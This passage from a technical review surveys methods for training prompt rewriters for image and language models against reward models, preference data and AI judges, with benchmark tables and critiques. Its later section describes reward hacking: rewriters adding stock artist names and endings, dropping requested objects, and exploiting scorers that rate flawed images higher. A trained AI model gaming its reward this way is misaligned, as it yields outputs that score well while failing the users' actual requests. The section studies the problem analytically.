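The average can't be a simple mean of the gains on the 24 points. Fifteen of those gains were above 5, which together with the other figures implies a simple mean of at least 5.4. The average may give more weight to the points that come up most often.

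The pattern makes sense for a rewriter that reasons. A language model can resolve a pronoun or describe an impossible scene in detail before the image model starts, whereas the position of text in the picture depends more on the image model. But the results compare the full system only with unmodified prompts. Without scores for the supervised rewriter alone, they can't separate the contribution of AlignEvaluator and GRPO from that of imitating Gemini. The benchmark also tests the same failures that the reward targets.

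*PromptEnhancer* promises evidence that people prefer the resulting images but reports no human preference rates. It also presents its rewriter as suitable for any image model but tests it only with HunyuanImage 2.1. PRIP has better evidence both that people prefer the resulting images and that the rewriter works with different image models.

### Asking a multimodal model to compare images

By 2025, general-purpose multimodal models could compare two images and explain which better fitted a prompt. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) used one of these models, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, as a judge in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*. They also skipped supervised fine-tuning because, in early experiments, it had made their rewriter explore less and overfit to the training prompts.

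The method starts with an ordinary chat model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in the main experiments. This model writes five versions of a user's prompt, and a frozen image model draws one image from each. The judge compares the images in pairs on quality, overall match to the prompt, and the match of physical details such as number, position and colour. To assess the overall match, it first breaks the prompt into questions. For "Four apples on a table", one question covers the number of apples, one covers the table, and one covers whether the apples are on it.

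The preferred image in each comparison gains a point and the other loses one, while a tie changes nothing. The judge sees each pair of the five images twice, once in each order, which should cancel out much of any tendency to favour the first image shown. This makes 20 ordered pairs and, with three criteria, 60 verdicts per prompt. The rewrites with the most and fewest points become the preferred and rejected pair for DPO, and the other three are discarded.

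Chen and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO because they found scores for single images too noisy. A judge might give the same picture a 3 one time and a 4 the next, yet consistently prefer one picture to another. Voting also gives the three criteria equal weight, whereas adding up raw scores would give the most influence to the criterion with the widest spread.

Training runs in rounds of 10,000 prompts. At the start of each round, the current rewriter becomes the new reference model and generates fresh candidates. These restore some of the trial and error that DPO otherwise lacks, but updating the reference model makes it easier for the rewriter to drift from where it started. The rewrites grew steadily longer during training. After six rounds, quality and aesthetics began to fall while the match to the prompt kept improving, so the team stopped there.

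The clearest results are on GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. For the image model FLUX.1-dev, the trained rewriter raised the overall score from 0.70 with the original prompts to 0.79. The untrained Llama model, given instructions and a few examples, reached 0.74, so training accounts for a little over half the gain. RePrompt, a rewriter trained with GRPO at around the same time, scored 0.76, but the comparison is uneven because it used a 3-billion-parameter model rather than a 70-billion-parameter one.

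The untrained model helped here, but in earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, GPT-4's rewrites lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's scores when it was given a popular prompt-writing template. Chen and colleagues suggest that newer image models benefit from expanded prompts because they learned from long, descriptive captions, while users still type short prompts.

The same experiments measured the cost of chasing beauty. The team trained a second rewriter with aesthetics as a fourth criterion, then had GPT-4o compare both rewriters' images with those from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The figures are win rates for the image model FLUX.1-schnell:

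| Prompts | Aesthetics | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.314 | 0.419 |
| Rewriter without the aesthetic criterion | 0.476 | 0.561 |
| Rewriter with the aesthetic criterion | 0.818 | 0.424 |

Adding one of the four criteria almost eliminated the improvement in how well images matched the prompt. The second rewriter often added objects and ornament, which distracted from the main subject. Promptist's designers had handled the same conflict by capping the relevance term. Here the developers offer two rewriters and let whoever deploys them choose.

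These win rates depend on a second AI judge, and automatic scores don't always match. With FLUX.1-dev, GPT-4o rated the first rewriter's images as more attractive than those from the original prompts, while the LAION aesthetic predictor scored them lower. Human ratings would help settle which is right.

The rewriters transferred well between image models. On FLUX.1-schnell, original prompts scored 0.67 on GenEval, the model's own rewriter reached 0.75, and a rewriter trained with Stable Diffusion 3.5 reached 0.79. The exception was JanusPro, whose GenEval score fell from 0.79 to 0.68 with a rewriter trained specifically for it. Its counting accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Yet rewriting greatly improved JanusPro's results on another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. Chen and colleagues suspect that JanusPro had overfitted to GenEval's style of prompt, so that any rewording hurt its score. T2I-CompBench++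 is also a more favourable test for the rewriter, which was trained on that benchmark's training prompts.

### One model as rewriter and judge

A fixed judge can't improve as the rewriter does. In *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used one model, the 8-billion-parameter VILA, as both rewriter and judge, so each update to the rewriter also changes the judge.

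Before training, the 8-billion-parameter VILA model picked the image that people had preferred only 48% of the time on a test set from Pick-a-Pic, no better than guessing. The team therefore began with supervised training on about 104,000 prompt pairs and 52,000 examples of judging. A larger version of VILA wrote the example reviews, and the team kept a review only if its scores agreed with the known answer for that pair of images. Some of those answers were human choices from Pick-a-Pic, so human preferences influenced the judge, but only by determining which AI-written reviews it learned from.

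In the main loop, the model writes eight versions of a prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from them. The model then scores each image from 0 to 5 on aesthetics, likely human preference and relevance, repeating the scoring three times and averaging the results to reduce noise. The highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites form a pair for DPO. The model also grades its own reviews for accuracy and clarity, and the best and worst reviews form further DPO pairs meant to improve its judging.

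| Stage | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 5.50 | 0.27 | 20.74 |
| After supervised training | 5.95 | 0.25 | 20.79 |
| After one round of DPO | 6.31 | 0.24 | 20.81 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 6.59 | 0.24 | 20.86 |

The aesthetic gain is large, but the images matched the request less closely. A third round changed almost nothing. In a small study, 20 volunteers chose the more appealing of two images. They preferred the final model's images to those from the original prompts 61% of the time, and to the supervised model's images 55% of the time. As with Promptist, this preference does not show whether the images still showed what the user wanted.

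There is little evidence that the judge improves itself. Its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic was 66.1% after supervised training and 66.4% after the first round of DPO. Still, the rewriter reached an aesthetic score of 6.59 with a judge that kept updating, compared with 6.26 with a fixed one. Yang and colleagues take this as support for self-rewarding. It could also mean that the rewriter and judge were converging on the same preferences, which raises scores on some measures without making the judge better at predicting what people prefer.

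The rewrites do cover a narrow range of styles. "Fantasy" and "intricate" were the most common words the team counted, sometimes repeated within a sentence, and Greg Rutkowski's name appears again. The supervised examples may have caused this as much as the loop did, since Promptist learned the same habits from human prompts.

### Rewriting while the image forms

Every rewriter described so far finishes its work before the image model starts. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, start with random noise and remove a little at each step, guided by the prompt. PromptLoop, the system Lee and Ye (2025) present in *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment*, uses those intermediate steps to change the prompt several times while a single image is forming.

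At a chosen step, the image model estimates what the finished image would look like. A multimodal language model takes this estimate, the user's request, the current prompt and the step number, and writes a new prompt for the remaining steps. "A photo of cat" might first become a black and white cat with green eyes against a blurred background, then a close-up of that cat. The scorer rates only the finished image. GRPO updates the language model while the image model stays frozen.

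Rewriting the prompt at every step would be slow and would require keeping both models in memory, so PromptLoop rewrites it at only a few steps. These steps are picked at random during training, which lets users choose the number of rewrites afterward. Lee and Ye found that the trained rewriter works without seeing the unfinished image, because it has learned what tends to help at each stage and can write the whole sequence of prompts in advance. Used this way, it requires no changes to the image model's software.

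They broke down the gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ImageReward as both the training reward and the measure:

| System | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.08 |
| Untrained language model as rewriter | −0.23 |
| Trained with GRPO, one rewrite | 0.43 |
| Several rewrites per image | 0.49 |
| Several rewrites, with sight of the unfinished image | 0.63 |

Ordinary training of a single rewrite made by far the biggest difference. Changing the prompt midway through image generation added 0.06, and letting the rewriter see the image as it formed added another 0.14.

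On SDXL, PromptLoop raised the ImageReward score from 0.72 to 1.09, compared with 1.01 for RePrompt. The HPSv2 score barely changed, from 0.2805 to 0.2807. Both scores are meant to predict human preferences, so how much the images seem to have improved depends on which one is used. Lee and Ye argue that changing only the prompt makes the system harder to exploit than retraining the image model does.

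PromptLoop transfers better from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL than the reverse. A rewriter trained with Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 1.09 on SDXL, practically the same as SDXL's own rewriter. A rewriter trained with SDXL scored 0.45 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, well above the original 0.08 but below the 0.63 from that model's own rewriter. PRIP showed a similar pattern, with larger gains on the stronger model.

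This kind of transfer is a practical reason to keep the image model frozen. Developers can also train the rewriter and the image model together, as Chen and colleagues note of Parrot, a 2024 system. Joint training lets each model adapt to the other, but improvements in the image model's weights don't carry over when the rewriter is used with a different generator.

### The designs side by side

| System | Scorer | Human judgement behind the score | Algorithm | Image model frozen | Other image models |
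|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIP (Zhan and colleagues) | ImageReward and HPSv2 | Preferences between images | PPO | Yes | Improved, including 82% human preference on SDXL |
| *PromptEnhancer* | AlignEvaluator, 24 points | Unstated; annotators chose rewrites for the supervised stage | GRPO | Yes | Not tested |
| Judge-scored rewriter (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL, comparing pairs | Written criteria only | DPO in rounds | Yes | Improved about as much as with its own model |
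| Self-rewarding rewriter (Yang and colleagues) | The rewriter itself | Pick-a-Pic choices helped filter the judge's training examples | DPO in rounds | Yes | Not tested |
| PromptLoop (Lee and Ye) | ImageReward in the main tests | Preferences between images | GRPO | Yes | Improved, less so from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 1.5 |

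## Rewriting prompts for language models, with and without a reward model

The image rewriters described so far write a new prompt for every request. Research on language models often has a different goal, which is to find one good instruction for a whole task, such as sorting news articles by subject, and put it in front of every input. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, treat these as two optimisation problems. Let r(x, p) be the score of a model's answer to input x under prompt p:

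One prompt for the task: choose p to maximise the average of r(x, p) over all inputs

One prompt for each input: for every x, choose p to maximise r(x, p)

The best prompts chosen separately for each input are at least as good as the best shared prompt, because every input could use the shared one. They are harder to find, because nobody knows the right answer to a new question when choosing its prompt.

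A program can find a shared prompt without a trained rewriter by asking a language model for candidate instructions, testing them on examples and keeping the best. The chosen prompt may suit the examples better than the task, though. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023), Cheng, Liu and colleagues ran a search method called OPRO on summarisation requests, and one of the final prompts was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?" Search methods have improved since then, but none is best on every task. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that its own search method had the highest average score of those compared but came first on only four of nine tasks.

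Developers can also train a model to write the shared prompt. *RLPE* (2026) does this to avoid the extra step of rewriting every query, since the finished prompt works without the model that wrote it.

### Rewards from task results

The simplest training signal is whether the rewritten prompt leads to better answers. In *PRewrite*, Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024) trained Google's PaLM 2-S to rewrite one instruction per dataset. A frozen copy of PaLM 2-S answered questions using the rewritten instruction, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones. PPO with a KL penalty then updated the rewriter. The procedure resembles InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage, but the reward comes from this comparison instead of a reward model.

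| Task | Initial prompt | Rewritten prompt | Best of ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 76.9% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 96.3% | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 24.1% | 29.3% | 30.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.9% | 52.0% | 53.6% |

The ten rewrites in the last column came from the trained rewriter, and a separate set of questions decided which was best.

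Some improvements came from tiny edits. The new AG News prompt mostly removed the numbers from a list of four categories. For Natural Questions, "Answer the question" became a paragraph that asked for at most 15 words and gave an example. Only exact matches count on this task, so a correct answer inside a long sentence scores zero. Part of the gain may therefore come from matching the answer format that the scoring requires.

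Kong and colleagues also changed the reward. On Natural Questions, partial credit for overlapping words raised the score from 29.3% to 30.6%. Rewarding prompts only for making the correct answer more probable (lowering its perplexity) reduced it to 12.7%, about half the score of the initial prompt. Combining the two rewards worked best, at 32.3%.

Personalised writing requires a different prompt for each document. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that rewrote prompts so that a frozen PaLM 2 model would finish emails, book reviews and Reddit comments as their authors would have. The original prompt contained the start of the document, some of the author's earlier writing, a summary of that writing, keywords and a description of the author's style. The T5 model could change the summary,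 keywords and style description.

To make supervised examples, the team shuffled and shortened these parts to create up to 65 versions of each prompt. PaLM 2 wrote a document from each version, and the version whose document best matched the author's real text became the target. The team measured the match with BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases, and then used BLEU as the reward for PPO.

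| BLEU score | Emails | Book reviews | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 9.59 | 5.00 | 13.13 |
| Supervised training only | 9.87 | 5.14 | 13.22 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 8.62 | 3.53 | 9.62 |
| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |

The supervised targets were very good prompts, scoring 20.88 on the emails, but T5 barely benefited from imitating them. Li and colleagues point out that the program chose them using the finished document. It might have picked a keyword because it appeared later in the real email, which the rewriter could not predict from the opening lines. Reinforcement learning alone failed because there were too many possible prompts to explore and the untrained T5 produced meaningless tokens.

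After both stages, the rewriter had learned to delete the summary, repeat important keywords and put keywords in the order they would probably appear. It also gave almost every email author the same style description, "the author is thorough, and they make the changes they have". The phrase "the author is thorough" seems to have prompted longer emails. A shared description is a strange result for personalisation, but BLEU measures overlap with a reference text and doesn't measure whether an email sounds like its author.

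*TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) addressed the same problem as PRewrite, using newer open models and GRPO. The main rewriter was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and a frozen Llama 3.1 8B from Meta answered the questions. Half the reward depended on the answer. Two AI judges graded it on most tasks, while on GSM8K a program checked it against the correct number. For the other half, the judges rated the rewritten prompt from 0 to 5 on whether it kept the meaning of the original instruction and followed common prompt-writing advice.

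| Rewriter | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instruction) | 56.3% | 82.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, untrained | 48.8% | 11.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.0% | 71.0% |
| GRPO | 59.2% | 83.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| PPO, best of three settings | 52.1% | 78.4% |

GRPO raised the GSM8K score from 11.9% to 83.6%, mostly by repairing damage done by the rewriter. Before training, Phi-4-mini had turned the one-word instruction "SOLUTION" into a request for a Python function that adds even numbers. The trained rewriter scored only 1.2 percentage points higher than the original instruction, a difference that could easily be chance with one training run and 1,000 test questions. PRewrite started from almost the same instruction, but its answering model scored only 29.9% with it, which left far more room for improvement.

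The summarisation results are hard to interpret. When Savolainen and colleagues trained a small Llama model as the rewriter, GPT-4o-mini's score for its news summaries fell from 3.79 to 3.44 out of 5. Yet in direct comparisons, the same judge preferred the trained version's summaries 67% of the time. It chose them in 94% of cases when they came second and in 39% when they came first. The team shuffled the order to balance out this bias, but the measure is still noisy. GPT-4o-mini had also been one of the two judges during training.

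Supervised training before reinforcement learning helped Li's T5 rewriter but hurt this Phi-4-mini one, probably because Phi-4-mini could already follow an instruction to rewrite a prompt, while T5 had to learn what a usable rewrite looked like. Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with supervised training in their image-prompt rewriter.

A reward from task results can also train a model to rewrite individual questions. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) uses GRPO for this, with a reward based only on how well a frozen model reasons from the rewritten question. The rewriter's instructions require it to preserve every fact, number and constraint and not to solve the problem itself.

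### Choices between two answers

Chatbot users seldom have a list of correct answers for their own tasks, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents APOHF, a method for this situation. The user supplies a few examples of the task or a first attempt at a prompt, and ChatGPT uses these to generate a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, the user sees answers produced with two of these prompts and picks the better one.

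APOHF learns a score for every prompt from these choices. A pretrained language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small neural network predicts the score from the embedding. After every choice, APOHF retrains the network on all the choices so far, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as InstructGPT's reward model. Because similar prompts have similar embeddings, a choice between two prompts also changes the predicted scores of prompts the user has never tried.

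The program must then decide which pair to show next. The first prompt is the one with the highest predicted score, h(x). The second maximises:

h(x) + ν × uncertainty(x)

The uncertainty is large when a prompt differs from the first one in ways that earlier comparisons haven't tested, and ν controls how much weight the uncertainty gets. Suppose ν is 1 and the best prompt has a predicted score of 0.8. A second prompt has a score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and a third has a score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4. APOHF shows the third alongside the best, because its total is 0.9 and the second's is only 0.75. Always showing the two prompts with the highest scores would waste the user's time on near-duplicates. At the end, APOHF recommends the prompt with the highest predicted score among those the user has tried.

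In the main experiment, on 30 simple tasks, a program simulated the user. It measured the accuracy of both prompts and chose one at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula using accuracy as the hidden score. A prompt with 90% accuracy therefore beats one with 40% in only about 62% of comparisons, and even a perfect prompt loses to a useless one 27% of the time. APOHF still found better prompts than random search and two other methods, one of which trains ten networks instead of one. However, the simulated choices followed exactly the formula that APOHF assumes, while real people may like long answers or change their minds about what they want.

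APOHF has a reward model in the original sense but does not train a policy, because ChatGPT writes all the candidate prompts before the first comparison. The learned scores apply to only one task, so each new task requires learning them again.

### A reward model fitted to old records

Sun and colleagues' method, Prompt-OIRL, trains a reward model without asking anyone for new feedback. It uses records from earlier tests of prompts on standard datasets, which include the questions, the prompts and whether each answer was correct. OIRL stands for offline inverse reinforcement learning. It is "inverse" because the method learns a reward function from data, and "offline" because it doesn't query the language model while learning.

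If s is the reward model's score for a question and prompt, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is:

−[ c × log sigmoid(s) + (1 − c) × log(1 − sigmoid(s)) ]

This is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier. It is computed for one combination of question and prompt at a time, whereas Bradley-Terry needs two items to compare. The score therefore has a natural zero, since s = 0 means a predicted 50% chance of a correct answer. The reward model consists of decision trees that take embeddings as input; these worked better than a neural network.

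For a new question, the reward model scores a set of candidate prompts, and only the highest-scoring one goes to the language model. With 110 candidates, this cost about $0.0006 per question for GPT-3.5, compared with about $0.10 for having GPT-3.5 answer with every prompt and check its own answers.

The team tested Prompt-OIRL on three sets of arithmetic problems with three language models. The training records covered six well-known prompts, including "Let's think step by step" and one that asks the model to imagine three experts. When the records covered several prompts, Prompt-OIRL did 8.8% better than using the best single prompt for every question. Matching the known prompts to questions gave an improvement of about 7%, and adding new prompts to the choice gave the rest. With records for only one prompt, the advantage was 24.3%, but that comparison is uneven because the baseline had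 to use that prompt, while Prompt-OIRL could also choose new ones.

On the hardest dataset, GSM8K, the reward model learned little. It correctly predicted whether GPT-3.5 would succeed on 65.6% of new questions, compared with 66.2% when GPT-3.5 checked its own answers. On the easier MAWPS problems, the reward model was right 96.0% of the time and GPT-3.5's self-check 66.2%. For Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, only 30% of the cases that the reward model marked as likely successes were correct. The reward model was also less accurate on new prompts, falling from 96.0% to 80.3% on MAWPS with GPT-3.5. This is a problem for using such a model to train a rewriter, because a rewriter produces new prompts.

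None of this involves human preferences. Sun and colleagues describe their goal as fitting prompts to a language model's preferences, in contrast to RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) suggests, as a hypothetical, that people could extend the method beyond arithmetic by grading the answers to different prompts. A later survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), still describes the method's data as labels for correct and incorrect answers.

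### Preference data without a reward model

Cheng and colleagues train a rewriter on preferences without turning them into scores. Their method, Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), starts from about 14,000 prompts in four public datasets, and each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. People judged the answers in three of the datasets, and GPT-4 judged those in the fourth, which supplies 5,000 of the prompts.

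ChatGPT received each prompt with both answers, labelled as good and bad. It compared the answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, then edited the prompt to make a model more likely to give an answer like the good one. For example, if people had preferred travel advice with a day-by-day plan, ChatGPT might add a request for one. The instructions required it to keep all the information in the original prompt, avoid copying details from the good answer, and make unsafe requests harmless.

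Supervised fine-tuning then trained the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to turn the original prompts into the edited ones. In use, the model takes only the user's prompt as input. Its training data contains no rejected rewrites, because the rejected answers served only to guide ChatGPT's edits.

The team measured the percentage of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the answer to the rewritten prompt, minus the percentage in which it preferred the answer to the original. Averaged over four test sets, the gains were:

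| Answering model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude v1.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.0 points | 19.3 points |
| gpt-4 | 10.1 points | 9.2 points |
| claude-2 | 8.8 points | 7.1 points |

With GPT-4 as judge, most of gpt-4's gain came from one test set, where it was 28 points. On the other three, it was between 2 and 6.3 points. BPO also tends to request fuller answers. The judge was instructed to ignore length, but a bias toward long answers may still account for some of the improvement.

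To check whether the preferences mattered, Cheng and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo rewrite prompts without seeing any answers. The gain fell from 22.0 points to 4.6, and on one test set the rewrites did worse than the original prompts. They attribute the difference to human feedback. They may be right, but the experiment also removed BPO's training on thousands of edits that ChatGPT made after seeing a good answer. Showing ChatGPT only the good answers, or swapping the labels at random, would have tested whether comparing good and bad answers helped.

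The team also compared BPO with PPO and DPO, using Vicuna, an open chat model. PPO and DPO here trained Vicuna to give better answers, while BPO left Vicuna alone and changed the prompts. These are again wins minus losses, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
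| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO and PPO together against the original model | +15.2 | +17.0 |
| BPO and DPO together against the original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |

Cheng and colleagues say that BPO outperforms both PPO and DPO. It clearly beat PPO, but practically tied with DPO. More usefully, BPO and DPO worked much better together than either did alone, so rewriting the prompt and training the answering model seem to fix partly different problems. BPO did not combine as well with PPO, and on the 7B model the two together improved on the original less than BPO did alone.

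BPO's mistakes are easy to see because its output is readable. Sometimes it makes a general request too specific, and when asked to improve a request for a summary, it may edit the passage as well as the instruction. Repeated rewriting makes the excess specificity worse. After five passes, a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code became a request for a detailed analysis of the length of the war, casualties and the Holocaust. Average results improved for four passes and dipped on the fifth.

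### Does a prompt rewriter need a reward model?

If plain imitation can already make good use of preferences, as BPO's results suggest, it is unclear what a reward model would add. The question is hard to answer partly because RLHF combines a learned scorer with training by trial and error, and most of these systems have only one of the two. PRewrite and TAPR use reinforcement learning without training a scorer, so evidence that reinforcement learning helps is not necessarily evidence for a reward model. APOHF and Prompt-OIRL train a scorer but use it only to choose among existing prompts. BPO uses neither reinforcement learning nor a learned scorer.

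Fairly good evidence supports training prompt rewriters by trial and error. Li and colleagues' rewriter hardly improved with supervised training to imitate excellent prompts, but improved a great deal once it was trained by testing its own. BPO has the same weakness in principle, because its rewriter must predict ChatGPT's edit to each prompt without the answers ChatGPT saw when making it. The rewriter also gets no feedback on whether its own rewrites work.

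*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, though not on prompt rewriting. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model generates many answers and then learns to imitate the successful ones. GRPO led by 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points in the two comparisons where both methods had the same number of attempts. On a third, selected set of prompts, it led by 10.9 points, and repeating the imitation for three rounds with fresh answers closed about 30% of that gap. The study covers only one synthetic family of tasks and one base model. It supports training a model on its own attempts, but because its rewards come from checking answers, it doesn't test whether a reward model trained on human preferences is worth having.

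A reward model is attractive when there is no correct answer to check against. The best evidence comes from images, where Zhan and colleagues' rewriter beat the unmodified prompts only after PPO training against models of human preference. For open-ended text, an AI judge could serve the same purpose, but TAPR's results on summaries show that such a judge can be erratic.

Imitation has its own advantages. A reward model reduces the difference between two answers to a number, whereas ChatGPT can compare the answers and add the reason for the preference to the prompt. BPO's training is stable, while one of TAPR's three PPO runs on Natural Questions collapsed to 4% accuracy. With imitation, the rewriter also has no score to exploit. Because BPO learned from answers by many models, one rewriter improved all the chat models in the main tests, from Llama 2 7B to gpt-4.

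DPO is a compromise that uses bad rewrites as well as good ones in training. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) trains a search-query rewriter with supervised fine-tuning, then with DPO-style preference training. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) trains a rewriter that rephrases text before machine translation. It uses a reward to rank several rewrites and takes the best and worst as the DPO pair, so it still needs a way to rank rewrites.

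None of these experiments compares the options on equal terms. TAPR's supervised and reinforcement-learning runs used different data. Cheng and colleagues gave BPO and PPO preferences from the same four datasets, but BPO also used ChatGPT, and PPO trained the answering model instead of a rewriter. A fair test would take one set of human preferences and one base model, train one rewriter on edits and another against a reward model fitted to the same preferences, and have people judge the answers. It would also need current answering models, because BPO's figures come from 2023, and even then its gain with gpt-4 was less than half its gain with gpt-3.5-turbo. On present evidence, a rewriter can improve open-ended answers without a reward model, at least for models of that period, but it is still unclear whether adding one would improve them further.

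## How prompt rewriters exploit their reward

According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), the sign of reward hacking in image generation is that scores go up while people judge the images to be worse. A rewriter of image prompts can exploit either the image model or the learned scorer, because its reward depends on both. For example, a rewrite can raise its score by adding an illustrator's name that the image model responds to strongly, or by steering the image toward landscapes, which the LAION aesthetic predictor scores highly. Training reinforces these gains just as it reinforces real improvements, because the update uses only the final score.

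Reward exploitation is often visible in the rewrites, as with Promptist's repeated use of Greg Rutkowski's name and the stock style description in Li and colleagues' email prompts. Other rewrites omit part of the request. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave Promptist a prompt for a raccoon in a top hat, holding a cane and a garbage bag. Promptist left out the bag and added "Trending on artstation".

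Adding stock words isn't always reward hacking by that standard, since Promptist's annotators generally preferred the resulting images. Losing the garbage bag is a clearer failure, and a scorer that mostly measures beauty may not penalise it.

### What the scorers miss

The most detailed study of these scorers' faults, from January 2026, is about training image models, not rewriters. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro with four different rewards:

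| Training reward | What it measures | Faults in the images |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Predicted human preference | Over-saturated colours, weaker match to the prompt |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Whether the requested objects appear | Simpler scenes, less attractive images |
| ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal model | Match to the prompt | Simpler scenes, less attractive images |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together | Both | Milder, but still saturated and unrealistic |

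Each reward, used alone, improved the measures most like itself, often while worsening others. All four also led to structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one flawed image and one sound one, as judged by people. It then checked which image each scorer rated higher:

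| Scorer | Sound image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

The team's remedy is the last scorer, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal model, answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The team needed only about 200 labelled images because it improved the question instead of training the model. A program collected the model's mistakes, used them to revise the question and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. The paper doesn't make clear whether the team tuned and tested the question on separate images, so the reported accuracy of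 80% may be too high.

Adding ArtifactReward to the HPSv2 reward raised the smaller Janus-Pro model's realism score on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o grades the images, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. With the larger model, HPSv2 alone had lowered the overall score from 0.469 to 0.451, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.488. These grades come from AI judges, since people labelled only the 202 pairs. Training also brought improvements along with the faults, as GPT-4o rated the smaller model's images as more realistic after training with any of the four rewards.

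The test on image pairs applies to rewriters because several of them use the same scorers. Promptist's aesthetic reward uses the kind of predictor that scored the flawed image higher in more than half the pairs. ImageReward, which PRIP and PromptLoop use, did best among the existing scorers but still got nearly a third of the pairs wrong.

The training results apply less directly to prompt rewriters. Reinforcement learning could change Janus-Pro's weights so that it drew more bent rackets, whereas a rewriter can only request images that a frozen model can already draw. But frozen models already draw hands with six fingers, and a scorer that fails to detect the extra finger gives the rewriter no reason to avoid prompts that produce it. Over-saturation probably carries over more easily, because a rewriter can request it in a few words. In Lee and Ye's examples, PromptLoop's rewrites for a city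 street and a mountain view both include "vibrant colors". A rewriter trained with an object detector might likewise remove everything from a scene except the objects that the detector checks. Hong and colleagues trained no rewriters, so these predictions remain untested.

### Loss of variety

In *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Promptist kept adding similar endings to different prompts. To test how much its training helped, they attached its most common endings to every prompt. One of these endings was "by greg rutkowski, digital art, realistic painting, fantasy, very detailed, trending on artstation".

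They also measured how much the rewrites of a single prompt differed. Each system wrote 16 rewrites, and an encoder turned them into vectors. The variety score is the average cosine distance between pairs of vectors, so identical rewrites score 0. The table gives the reward first and the variety score in brackets:

| Rewriter | Lexica | DiffusionDB | COCO captions | Short ChatGPT-written prompts |
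|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.64 (0.13) | 0.58 (0.13) | 0.54 (0.11) | 0.76 (0.19) |
| Promptist, trained with PPO | 0.76 (0.09) | 0.76 (0.10) | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.76 (0.12) |
| Promptist's common endings | 0.72 (0.26) | 0.69 (0.15) | 0.75 (0.12) | 0.82 (0.17) |
| PAG, the team's method | 0.99 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.33) | 0.88 (0.32) | 0.88 (0.32) |

PPO reduced variety on all four sets of prompts. On two of them, adding stock endings to the prompts earned a higher reward than using the trained rewriter. Hao and colleagues had found that Promptist easily beat six popular strings of modifiers, but they scored each string separately. Yun and colleagues used endings that Promptist had learned and counted only the best result for each prompt.

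The PPO objective doesn't actually call for a single ending. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

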